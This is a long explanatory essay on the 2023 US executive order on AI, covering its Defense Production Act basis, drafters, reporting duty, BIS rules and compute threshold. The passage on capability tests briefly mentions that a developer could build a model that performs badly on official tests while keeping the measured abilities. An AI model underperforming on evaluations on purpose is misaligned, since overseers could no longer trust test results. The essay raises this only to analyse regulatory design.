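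They also had little to gain from suing. When Biden signed the order, no model had crossed the threshold. Henshall cites an estimate by Epoch, a research organization, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with about a fifth of the computing power needed to reach it. A successful lawsuit would have spared a company some paperwork, but it could have damaged relations with a government that the company might want as a customer. If the order had required licences, a refusal could have delayed a leading model for months, and the developer would then have had good reason to challenge the president's authority.

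### An Act that keeps expiring

Licences based on the DPA would also have depended on temporary powers. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950. Congress missed the deadline in 2025, and the powers lapsed on 30 September. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not issue new priority contracts during the gap, though they could arguably still place orders under old ones.

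Congress has since moved the expiry date three times:

- In November 2025 it revived the powers until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).
- In December 2025 it used the annual defence bill to extend them to 30 September 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records.
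- In September 2026 it extended them to 11 December 2026, through a short clause in a stopgap funding bill. The Congressional Record (2026) prints the clause, and the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026) gives 2 September as the date of Trump's signature.

Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) noted that, at the end of October 2026, Congress had still not decided what to do about the funding and legal powers due to expire on 11 December. Section 705 is less exposed than the rest of the Act because its wording lets the government keep collecting information for two years after the Act lapses. A licensing scheme based on Title I would not have had that two-year extension.

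A bill before Congress would extend the Act to September 2031 and limit the priority powers in Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee voted 41 to 0 for it in April 2026. The bill would narrow the route that Hammond's argument depends on, but only somewhat, because a president can declare a national emergency without Congress.

### How far the law explains the order

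The law is enough to explain why the order did not create a general licence. Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, attended a briefing before the order's release. She told Henshall that a senior official said Biden had asked his team to find every lever and pull them all. But the president had no power to license AI models across the board. Toner thought that the White House was "putting the ball in Congress's court".

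Legal limits do not fully explain why Biden's order left out licensing. A 2018 export-control statute lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends specified goods, software or technology abroad. The 2023 order did not apply this power to model releases, though the government used it on AI models in June 2026. An export licence would not have covered training or sales to American customers, but a company that offered its model worldwide could hardly have ignored the requirement.

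Biden also had considerable control over what federal agencies bought, so he could have told them to buy AI only from developers that met a safety standard, much as Microsoft had suggested for critical uses. He could also have asked Congress for a licensing law. His decision to rely on reports and guidance therefore depended partly on what his advisers thought would work.

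## Who drafted the order, and what reasons did they give for its design?

White House staff wrote the order between the spring and October of 2023, under Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. They spoke publicly about why they hurried, what they wanted to learn from developers and how poor the tests for AI were. But none of the leading drafters appears to have explained publicly why the order did not require licences, so any account of that decision rests partly on inference.

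### The people in charge

Reed oversaw national AI policy for Biden, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bruce Reed*. He was a veteran Democratic policy adviser, not a technologist, and he stayed in charge of the work after the order was signed. CIO Dive reported that he would chair regular meetings with agency heads to keep them to the order's deadlines. Three months after the signing, he convened the White House AI Council, a group of senior officials from many departments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024).

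Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, recalled the president telling him, "We can't move at a normal government pace," in an interview for Boak and O'Brien's *Biden signing new AI order* (2023). Biden thought the government had been late to deal with social media, and that young people's mental health was suffering as a result.

Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. She was an applied physicist who had spent 15 years as a venture capitalist in Silicon Valley, according to WIRED's *The Behind the Scenes Technowizardry of Arati Prabhakar* (2024). She had run NIST earlier in her career, and that experience may have helped the agency get so much of the order's technical work, though that is a guess.

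Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar from Georgetown University, was the White House's special adviser on AI. Press accounts of the drafting have much less about him than about Reed and Zients, and he gave his fullest explanation of the policy only after leaving office.

Outside the White House, the Commerce Department and the Department of Homeland Security led work on the national security recommendations, Landers and Barr reported in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order* (2023). Commerce was an obvious choice to run the reporting requirement because it already included NIST and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

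High-level support affected how the order was carried out. Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Henshall that the president, the vice president and the chief of staff all backed it. Trump's 2019 order on AI had lacked such support, he said, and only one department had carried it out properly.

### Meetings with company chiefs and critics

Biden saw ChatGPT demonstrated at the White House in the spring of 2023, in March according to WIRED and in April according to Landers and Barr. Aides also showed him fake images of himself and his dog, and fake videos of himself. Reed said the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone", and mentioned software that could copy a voice from three seconds of sound. According to Boak and O'Brien, these fakes led Biden to give priority to labelling AI-generated material. This is one of the few cases where a named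 official's account connects the president's own concerns to a particular part of the order.

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. She told them they had "an ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" to make their products safe. Twelve days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked senators to create a licensing agency for AI.

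The White House also consulted people who distrusted the companies. In June Biden met a group of critics and researchers at the Fairmont Hotel in San Francisco and told them, "This is important. Take as long as you need." They included Tristan Harris, a former Google employee whose Center for Humane Technology campaigns against the harms of social media, and Joy Buolamwini, who had shown that commercial face-analysis software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that Reed later joined as head of AI, also attended.

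Tristan Harris and Biden both treated social media as a warning about acting too late. Several senators had made the same comparison in May without Harris's help, so he shouldn't be credited with the president's view. The consultation also extended well beyond a few well-known critics. Prabhakar later described hundreds of conversations with people who built, used, financed or were affected by AI, and hundreds of written responses to a public request for comments.

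Reed offered one lighter explanation. At Camp David, he and Biden had watched a *Mission: Impossible* film in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, and he said the president "saw plenty more to worry about" afterwards. The White House had already been working on AI for months when the film came out in July.

### Obama's part

Biden and Barack Obama discussed AI over lunch in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months*, Obama then joined conversations about possible rules with Zients, Reed and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. He also spoke to company leaders, academics and campaigners, and met Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, to discuss how to regulate AI.

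TheBlaze, citing NBC News, wrote that Obama did some of the early work toward getting companies to let others test their models before release. Zients called his advice "critical". The headline that Obama helped "draft" the order goes further than the evidence, because these accounts describe advice and persuasion but don't mention him writing any of the text. The accounts also come mainly from the two presidents' aides, who had reason to present the collaboration favorably.

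### The promises of July 2023

On 21 July seven companies gave the White House a set of voluntary commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, among them IBM, Nvidia and Adobe. The companies promised, among other things, to:

- test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks;
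- protect the weights of unreleased models from theft;
- share information about risks with governments and with one another;
- develop watermarks or other ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and pictures;
- publish reports on what their models could do and where they fell short.

Most of these promises applied only to models more powerful than those the companies had already released. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulation on the same subjects came into force. No official was assigned to check compliance, and a company that broke a promise faced no specific penalty, although the Federal Trade Commission can sometimes treat a broken public promise as deception.

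The administration presented the commitments as the first stage of its policy. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) calls them "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" and says the order built on them. It also announces that Apple had become the sixteenth company to sign. Before the order, the Associated Press (2023) described Prabhakar as relying in part on cooperation from large technology firms.

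The reporting duty built on the promises the companies made in July to test their models and guard the weights. In October Biden ordered the Commerce Department to find out what tests developers above the threshold had run and how they protected their weights. A company that had kept its promises would already have had most of what it needed to report. The drafters therefore added a legal duty to disclose without requiring much new conduct, which may help explain why the leading developers didn't fight it.

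Companies had promised in July to publish reports about their models, but the reports required by the order went only to the government.

### The final review

Drafting continued through the autumn. Biden's Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his council of outside science advisers. Landers and Barr report that he told his advisers to take the time they needed. This seems to conflict with Zients's account that Biden was in a hurry, though Biden may have said both at different stages.

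On Thursday 26 October, Biden met his aides in the Oval Office to settle the text. They had planned to spend 30 minutes on it but took 70, in a week when Biden was also dealing with the war between Israel and Hamas, a mass shooting in Maine and the choice of a new House speaker. Boak and O'Brien don't report any changes he made to the text. He signed the order the following Monday.

### How far officials said they would go

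Helen Toner recalled an unnamed official saying in a briefing that Biden had asked for every lever. Zients soon confirmed this on the record, telling ABC News that Biden had "directed his team to move fast and pull every lever" and that one of the best levers was listening to experts. Reed likewise called the order "the next step in an aggressive strategy to do everything on all fronts".

Taken literally, these statements mean that the drafters left licensing out because they had no legal means of imposing it. But they also made little use of export controls and federal buying power against unsafe models, so "every lever" was partly a slogan.

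A senior official told reporters that the White House was going "as far as is appropriate". The official was explaining why the order did not tell the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice in detail how to enforce the law. The remark was not about whether developers should need permission, so it can easily mislead when quoted alone.

Officials also told CIO Dive that they had not considered restrictions such as taking models that were already public off the market. This fits their description of the compute threshold as a measure aimed at the next generation of models. It does not show whether they had discussed licences for future models and rejected them.

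Public hostility to regulation is unlikely to explain the order's design. Keegan noted in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* (2023) that recent surveys showed most Americans favoured regulating AI and that some executives had "practically begged" for it.

### Prabhakar's argument from medicine

Prabhakar gave the most useful stated reason two weeks after the signing, at *The Future of AI Governance* (Cuéllar and Prabhakar, 2023), an event at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. She said that everyone's hopes of controlling AI depended on good methods for finding out whether a model was safe, trustworthy and effective, and that researchers had made "only the barest beginning" on them. Developers had added safeguards to their models, but users had broken many of them within days or weeks of release.

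Prabhakar compared the state of AI with medicine before clinical trials, when anyone could sell a potion as a cure and nobody knew what it would do. This explains why the drafters gave NIST the job of developing tests. It is also consistent with the objection that licensing officers would have had no agreed test to apply, though she did not draw that conclusion in her remarks.

The history of drug regulation only partly supports Prabhakar's comparison. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred people, Congress required companies to show the government evidence that a new drug was safe before they sold it. Until 1962, it did not require them to prove in controlled trials, the kind Prabhakar had in mind, that their drugs worked. Federal officials therefore reviewed new drugs for 24 years before the law required such trials. But they could at least rely on animal tests for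 poisons, and AI testers in 2023 had no agreed equivalent.

In June 2024 she added a second difficulty. She told Hendrix in *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2024) that the real question is whether a model is safe enough for a particular use, although people want to know whether it is safe in general. Giving medical advice is a very different task from suggesting ideas for a poem. Her argument supports IBM's proposal to regulate AI by its use, but shares its weakness, because a model that can help with a biological weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it for writing poems.

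Prabhakar's third point was that the technology was getting cheaper. MosaicML, a start-up, had spent $450,000 to train a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had cost more than $4 million. Developers could adapt an existing open model to a specialised purpose for as little as $100. She said policy had to take account of how fast AI was spreading. A licence for the largest training runs would not have covered most of these developers, but the reporting duty didn't cover them either, so the falling cost doesn't explain why the drafters preferred reports.

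She explained the duty only briefly, saying the government would monitor very large uses of computing power "so we have awareness when a new frontier AI model is being trained". Toner, who did not write the order, gave Henshall a fuller interpretation. In her view, a few companies were telling the government that they did not know what their systems could do and that the systems might be dangerous, and the government was replying that it needed to know more.

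### Buchanan's argument from the railways

Buchanan defended the policy in an interview with Ezra Klein of *The New York Times* in March 2025, after Trump revoked the order. He argued that the right amount of safety work helps people adopt a technology faster. His example was the early American railways, which had so many fatal accidents that travellers were wary of them. Signals that kept trains apart, air brakes and standard-width tracks made the railways safer, which helped them grow. He said the White House had studied this history and discussed it with Biden.

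The railway example is evidence against the claim that safety measures always slow an industry down. It is less helpful for choosing between voluntary and compulsory measures, because the railways eventually had both. George Westinghouse had patented his air brake by 1869, but many freight trains still lacked one when Congress made power brakes and automatic couplers compulsory in 1893. That law set requirements for equipment but did not require officials to approve each train before it ran, so the example offers little support for licences. It supports binding safety standards, which the order did not set for AI developers, at least as well as it supports guidance.

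Klein pressed Buchanan on why a government that expected such a powerful technology had done so little to control it beyond asking for safety data. Buchanan replied that officials should understand what a policy would do before they adopt it. He thought it reasonable to expect a great change without yet having a detailed plan for 2027 or 2028. His team had tried to build institutions, such as the AI Safety Institute at NIST, that a later administration could use to decide on stronger rules.

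Buchanan's answer is the closest thing to a drafter's explanation for the order's restraint. It matches the order's text, which asks officials in several places to study stronger measures. But he was defending his record more than a year later and talking about AI policy in general, so his answer is weak evidence of what the drafters decided about licensing in 2023.

### What each camp could claim

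The White House faced pressure from groups that wanted different things. Researchers worried about catastrophe wanted the government to watch the most capable models. Civil rights and labour groups pressed the White House to deal with harms people were already suffering, such as biased hiring software and mistaken arrests after faulty face recognition. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union, which met White House officials, wanted them to hold "the tech industry and tech billionaires accountable".

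Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, wrote that the order's scale suggested an effort to "paper over" the tension between these factions. This was a journalist's inference, but the order's contents make it plausible.

| Group | What it could claim | What it did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers worried about catastrophe | Reports on the largest models, red-teaming guidance, screening of synthetic DNA orders | A power to stop a dangerous model |
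| Civil rights and labour groups | Safeguards for government use of AI, guidance on how employers monitor workers | New binding rules for private employers, firm limits on police use |
| Large developers | Duties close to their July promises, easier visas for AI specialists | Freedom from compulsory reports |
| Competition advocates | A request to the Federal Trade Commission to protect competition, a pilot scheme to give researchers computing power | Binding action against dominant firms |

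Civil rights groups got the strictest safeguards, but these applied mainly to the government's own use of AI, and even there policing was a difficult area. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the administration's earlier statement of AI principles, told Boak and O'Brien that law enforcement's use of AI, including at the border, was one of the biggest challenges within the government. The order asked the attorney general for a report on AI in criminal justice. Toner thought much of this field was outside the president's control because most American police work for states and cities.

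The large developers disagreed about licensing. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for it, while Google had argued against a new agency, but all of them could accept a reporting duty. Developers of open-weight models had separate objections concerning control over models after release. Competition advocates gained the least from the order, because the Federal Trade Commission was free to ignore its request.

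### RAND and its funders

In December 2023 Politico reported that staff of RAND, the research organization led by Jason Matheny, had helped write the order. It said they had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the reporting duty. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican and fierce critic of the order, repeated these findings in a letter to Matheny that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He added that, days before the signing, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help.

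A RAND spokesperson said that its staff had provided initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. RAND later told Fox News that Matheny, its chief executive, had "no role" in crafting the order. These statements are compatible with Politico's report, since staff can supply drafts without their chief executive, but RAND and Politico differed on how much the staff had contributed.

The funding made the story controversial. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI, according to Cruz. Two months before the RAND story, Politico had reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, as Lazzaro (2023) recounted in *Fortune*. Open Philanthropy had also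 funded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny founded and where Buchanan had worked.

Cruz inferred that large AI companies were using these connections to shape rules that would protect them from competitors. Some of his evidence is wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, which it was not. He also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, although Matheny had stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest.

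Even the accurate connections don't prove that donors directed the policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* makes the same point about Buchanan and Matheny, though it is generally critical of the network. Fox News noted that the order mirrored goals of effective altruism, the charitable movement from which Open Philanthropy grew, and quoted the order's statement that benefiting from AI requires reducing its risks. Almost everyone in the debate would have agreed with that statement.

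Cruz had a better argument when he claimed that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND official, made in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. The overlap supports Politico's account of RAND's influence, but other researchers, including Anderljung and colleagues in July, had been proposing similar measures for months.

RAND probably helped shape the details of the reporting duty. But Matheny had told Congress that the country needed licences for powerful models, and section 4 gave nobody the power to refuse a licence.

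## How was a duty to report supposed to make AI safer?

Reports could make AI safer only by changing what companies and officials did. Developers knew far more about their models than the government did, and regular reports were supposed to narrow that gap. Officials would build expertise from the reports, companies would test more because officials would see the results, and an agency or Congress could then act on the evidence.

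The drafters never published this reasoning in full, but researchers soon did. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives reporting three goals: to make people aware of risks, to encourage developers to manage them better, and to give policymakers enough knowledge to respond. A fairly small circle of people defended this theory. Noam Kolt's co-authors included Lennart Heim and Thomas Woodside, who also argued for reporting in separate work. Kolt did his work on the paper at Google DeepMind, whose models the duty was likely to cover.

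### What the government could learn

OpenAI and Google had not disclosed how much computing power they used to train GPT-4 and Gemini, according to *OpenAI and other tech giants will have warn US government*, a January 2024 news story. Officials could only estimate whether the next models would cross the order's threshold. If companies had to disclose planned training runs, officials would know directly. This is the least doubtful part of the theory that reporting would make AI safer.

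Test results are harder, because a report contains only what the developer has found. If its testers miss a dangerous ability, the government will miss it too. Kolt and colleagues also point out that the order did not specify exactly what the reports had to contain or what form they should take. One company could send detailed results and another a short summary, and both could claim to have complied. Companies had to hand over any red-teaming results they had on four named subjects, but, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes, they never had to perform specific evaluations. Because of the red-teaming requirement, the paper slightly overstates the case when it says they never had to report that a particular capability had emerged.

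The reports also had to be accurate to be useful. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers might send inaccurate or incomplete information, by accident or on purpose, and suggest legal penalties and independent auditors. Officials had the power to inspect a company's records, but they would have needed to know what to look for.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that developers have only weak incentives to mislead in their reports, citing a California law that requires them to publish how they assess and reduce the risks of using AI internally. Biden's order required no such public document, so outsiders had nothing to compare with a company's private answers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats disclosure as one remedy for the lack of information, alongside third-party evaluation and whistleblower protection. The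 order's reporting section provided for neither of the other two.

### Whether officials could use it

Kolt and colleagues say that a government body can make good use of reports only if it can keep them secret, understand them, respond to them, and do so impartially. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments would need time and talent to develop.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which collected the reports, was used to running confidential surveys but not to testing AI models for biological or cyber risks. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialist agencies might be better recipients for reports in their own fields.

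Secrecy made it easier for companies to be frank about their models, but it also limited who could learn from the reports. Kolt and colleagues propose a scheme in which training details would go only to the government, while information about risks and safeguards would also reach independent experts and any developer that shared its own. The order created no such exchange. A company that discovered a new danger had to tell the government, but only its voluntary promise of July 2023 committed it to telling its competitors.

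### Would companies test more?

The order did not require red-teaming, but Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that the reporting duty would still "strongly push companies" to do it. A company that reported no test results, or no measures to protect its model weights, would look irresponsible to the government. Heim and Koessler think this pressure is justified for testing, because a model above the compute threshold deserves a closer look. They are more cautious about pressure to adopt security measures, which they would let a company relax if it could show that its model was safe.

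Woodside, a colleague of Helen Toner's, made a similar point in a 2024 article for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). He wrote that a company already testing its models could report the results with little extra effort, and that the government needed to know if a company was not testing. But he found the order ambiguous about whether companies had to test their models at all.

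The duty could also have had the opposite effect. Kolt and colleagues warn that some developers may avoid rigorous tests if the law makes them disclose the results. A bad result could damage a company's reputation or help someone sue it, and the company can avoid creating that evidence by not running the tests. They suggest a "safe harbour", a rule that protects companies from liability for what they report, but the order did not include one.

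Heim and Koessler are probably right about the leading developers of 2023. These companies had promised to test new models, so officials who received an empty report would have known that the company had broken its word. The reports were also confidential, which reduced the risk of embarrassment or lawsuits. A newcomer that had made no promise would have felt less pressure.

However, this argument is mainly about whether companies test at all. A company that wanted to look responsible could have chosen easy tests or stopped before it found anything alarming. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of companies' testing before and after the duty began, so its effect is still unknown.

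### What if a model failed?

The drafters did not specify what should happen if a company reported that its model had failed the safety tests. Commerce Secretary Raimondo expected her department to judge whether a company's precautions were enough, but Toner told Henshall that it was "totally unclear" what would follow such a report.

Toner's reading is closer to the text. Officials could form an opinion of a company's precautions, but the order gave that opinion no legal effect. SecurityWeek's *AI Companies Will Need to Start Reporting Their Safety Tests* reports an interview in which Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said the government wanted to know that systems were safe before their release and that companies had to "meet that bar". But according to the same story, companies did not yet have to follow a common testing standard, so it is hard to say what the bar was.

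A company that refused to report could face prosecution under the Defense Production Act, which sets a penalty of up to $10,000 or a year in prison for anyone who wilfully withholds required information. But a company that reported an alarming result on time had met its obligation and could still release the model.

Officials could still have pressed the company in private, warned other agencies or asked Congress for new powers. Raimondo never explained which of these she had in mind. At an event at Stanford University in January 2024, she said that companies would share their safety data "so we can review it", but did not say what the government might do afterwards.

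Woodside defended the order as a hedge, because experts disagreed about whether severe risks were close. Reporting would give the government an early warning if the risks appeared, and would mean only some extra paperwork for a few rich companies if they didn't. This is a good argument for reporting, but Woodside acknowledged that an early warning "helps little if there can be no response to it".

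He therefore wanted Congress to put the duty into law, with an office to analyse the reports and a way to decide which tests companies must run. Congress could also require companies to offer models with advanced hacking abilities first to defenders of critical infrastructure, or give the government a temporary power to halt a dangerous system. Congress did none of this before Trump revoked the order. Even if the government couldn't halt a system, a warning might have given power grid operators time to fix their software. A warning would have been much less useful against a model whose weights were about to be published.

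### The survey of January 2024

BIS issued its first request on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. It was a compulsory survey of companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. BIS later called the survey a pilot.

The survey let BIS start quickly because the agency could use its existing rules for studies of the defence industry. But the law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) explains that those rules contain no automatic duty to report. Companies must respond only after BIS issues a survey. A company therefore had no obligation under those rules to disclose a project officials had not heard of, which was a serious gap in a scheme meant to reveal new projects.

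### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 9 September 2024 BIS released a proposed rule that would have made companies come forward themselves. Its text appeared in the Federal Register (2024) two days later. It set out the following procedure:

- Every quarter, a company would email BIS about any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large computing cluster it was acquiring or developing. It would also have to include such activities planned for the next six months.
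- BIS would then send detailed questions about training, security, model weights and red-teaming results, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
- The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven days to respond to follow-up questions, though it could ask for more time on these.
- A company that had stopped all such work would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

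BIS kept the order's threshold for models but planned to survey models trained on biological data separately. It also narrowed the definition of a large cluster by raising the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them technology companies with ample resources. The range is oddly wide, given that the bureau had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, but officials may have kept it vague to protect the companies' answers. The bureau expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each for 15 companies. That is a little over eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Woodside put the computing cost of training a model above the threshold at hundreds of millions of dollars, so the paperwork would have been a very small expense by comparison.

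The quarterly timetable worked better for reporting plans than emergencies. If a company answered BIS's questions in May and its testers discovered a week later that a new model could automate cyberattacks, the proposed rule would not have required an immediate alert. The company's next notice would have been due on 15 July, and it would then have had 30 days to answer new questions, so officials might not have heard of the discovery until mid-August unless they asked sooner. The company could also have released the model in June without notifying BIS, because the notices covered only training runs and computing clusters.

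BIS justified each category of information by its value to national defence. It wanted to know how many companies were building these models so that it could decide whether the government needed to encourage more development. Test results would show whether a model was reliable enough for military equipment, where an accident could kill someone. Cybersecurity details would show whether an enemy could disable or manipulate the model. Red-teaming results would help the government prepare for hostile states or terrorists using similar models.

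These reasons tied the duty more closely to the Defense Production Act than the order had. They also show that BIS expected to use the reports mainly for decisions about defence supplies and investment. The proposal mentions ensuring "adequate safeguards" against theft and misuse, but it gives BIS no power to order a developer to add any. BIS's press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the information vital for ensuring that AI met "stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the proposed rule set no such standards.

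### What is not public

The public could comment on the proposal until 11 October 2024. BIS does not appear to have finalized the rule or published a formal withdrawal, either before Trump revoked the order in January 2025 or since.

Companies did send reports. BIS said in its proposal that it had collected information through the January survey. Reviewing the order's first year, the White House listed the compulsory reports among its accomplishments and confirmed that companies had made notifications. Heim and Koessler found that, as of July 2024, nobody had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations, so the early reports may have dealt more with planned models than finished ones.

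The government does not appear to have published the names of the companies it surveyed, the number that replied or anything they reported. It has also not disclosed whether any report described a dangerous ability or led officials to ask a company to change its plans. The Defense Production Act requires the government to keep this information secret unless the president decides that doing so would harm national defence. People outside the government therefore cannot check whether the reports made a model safer, but the lack of published results does not suggest that companies ignored the survey.

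## Why did the order use a compute threshold instead of capability tests?

The order defined a dual-use foundation model by its dangerous abilities, but in 2023 there was no accepted test for those abilities. The order's interim rule instead used training compute, the total number of operations in a training run. Officials said little in public about why they chose this measure, and the fullest defence of using a compute threshold comes from researchers.

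### How to estimate training compute

The usual estimate of a language model's training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model processes in training. The six is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

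Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model it released in July 2024, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its training compute was about:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is 38 per cent of the order's threshold of 10^26. A model with a trillion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens would have just crossed it:

6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

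The second example assumes a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. If the trillion-parameter model used 100 billion parameters per token, the same training would take about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

Another way to estimate compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip when Biden signed the order, is rated at about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Training runs rarely reach a chip's full speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, and 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. A company with 25,000 H100s would need almost four months.

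Heim and Koessler estimate that such a run would cost about $70 million, assuming that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. At that price, seventy million chip-hours would cost about $125 million, so their estimate implies that the chips run closer to full speed. Neither amount includes salaries or the experiments before the final run.

### The lower line for biology

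The order set a threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. On the same assumptions, that much computation takes about 70,000 chip-hours, or a month on 100 H100s. Renting the chips would cost about $125,000, which a well-funded university laboratory could afford.

A general-purpose threshold of 10^23 operations would have been far too low. According to Epoch AI, the research organization that estimated GPT-4's compute, the first models to pass that level were game-playing systems such as the Go program AlphaGo Master. The first language models passed it two years later.

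Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. By July 2024 they knew of one that had apparently crossed the order's lower threshold for biological models. But they were unsure that a compute threshold suits biology at all, because researchers had little evidence on how closely a biological model's abilities follow its training compute. For tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, data quality matters much more than compute. A low threshold could therefore burden many harmless academic projects and still miss a dangerous model trained on a small, carefully chosen dataset.

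### The case for counting operations

Even a perfect capability test could not have covered planned training runs, which the drafters wanted companies to report, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. A capability trigger would also have relied on tests that were optional, so a company that ran none might never have found out that it had to report.

Training compute avoids both problems. Heim and Koessler point out that large runs tie up tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so developers plan them carefully and have an estimate of the compute before they begin. Compute is easy to calculate and hard to reduce without making the model worse, at least with a given design and training method.

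The cost of a training run also rises roughly in proportion to its compute, so a high threshold spares most start-ups and academics without a separate exemption.

A compute threshold also makes it clearer who must comply. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests adding one to proposals that refer only to "advanced systems" or "systems with dangerous capabilities", because such phrases leave the proposals' scope uncertain.

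A cloud provider could check a developer's compute figure against its own records of chip use, without seeing the model or its data, but nobody had set up such a check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that both the American and European thresholds relied on companies' own figures. Software can identify AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against a company that is trying to hide a training run.

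Capability tests were much less developed. The first paper on evaluating models for dangerous capabilities came out only in 2023, according to Heim and Koessler. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answers, and failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. A company could also choose favourable tests, or build a model that did badly on official tests but kept the abilities they were meant to measure.

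Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Henshall that experts did not know how to define which models were dangerous enough to qualify. He called computing power a "crude proxy" for a model's capabilities, which were what policymakers cared about. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, said in an Associated Press story carried by KSL that the compute figure was by general consensus "sort of the best thing we have".

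Biden's advisers were also used to thinking about AI in terms of computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025, Buchanan traced his belief in the importance of computing power to research between 2018 and 2020 on "scaling laws", the observed pattern that models improve predictably as developers train them with more compute. In the summer of 2020 he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States should focus on computing power rather than data. The next year he joined a small White House group that shared this view and spent 2021 and 2022 putting in place export controls on advanced chips.

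People with this background would naturally have thought of compute when they needed a threshold. But Buchanan was explaining the chip controls, so applying his explanation to the order's reporting duty is an inference.

### A line above every existing model

Officials set the threshold at 10^26 operations to exclude existing models. A senior official told CIO Dive that it "will not catch any system currently on the market". Scharre, who attended a White House briefing, told Henshall that an official there expected the next generation of leading models to cross it. GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that compute, and Epoch estimated that training compute was doubling every six months. At that rate, a training run would reach the threshold about 14 months after GPT-4's.

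The drafters' choice of 10^26 therefore did not rest on a finding that models became dangerous at that level. Heim and Koessler describe it as a threshold for models "above the frontier", whose abilities are the hardest to predict. They also argue that stricter duties should generally have higher thresholds, because a stricter duty burdens a company more when it is applied by mistake. By that reasoning, the drafters could have set a lower threshold for the order's light reporting duty, perhaps 10^25, the line the EU chose. Officials would then have received reports on models like GPT-4 and had some practice reading them before more capable models arrived.

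The Commerce Department could have changed the compute threshold. The order, as published in the Federal Register, required the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, after consulting the secretaries of state, defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. This instruction did not limit the conditions to compute, so the Secretary could have adopted a capability test once a good one existed. The department had not changed the threshold when Trump revoked the order.

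### Does more compute mean more danger?

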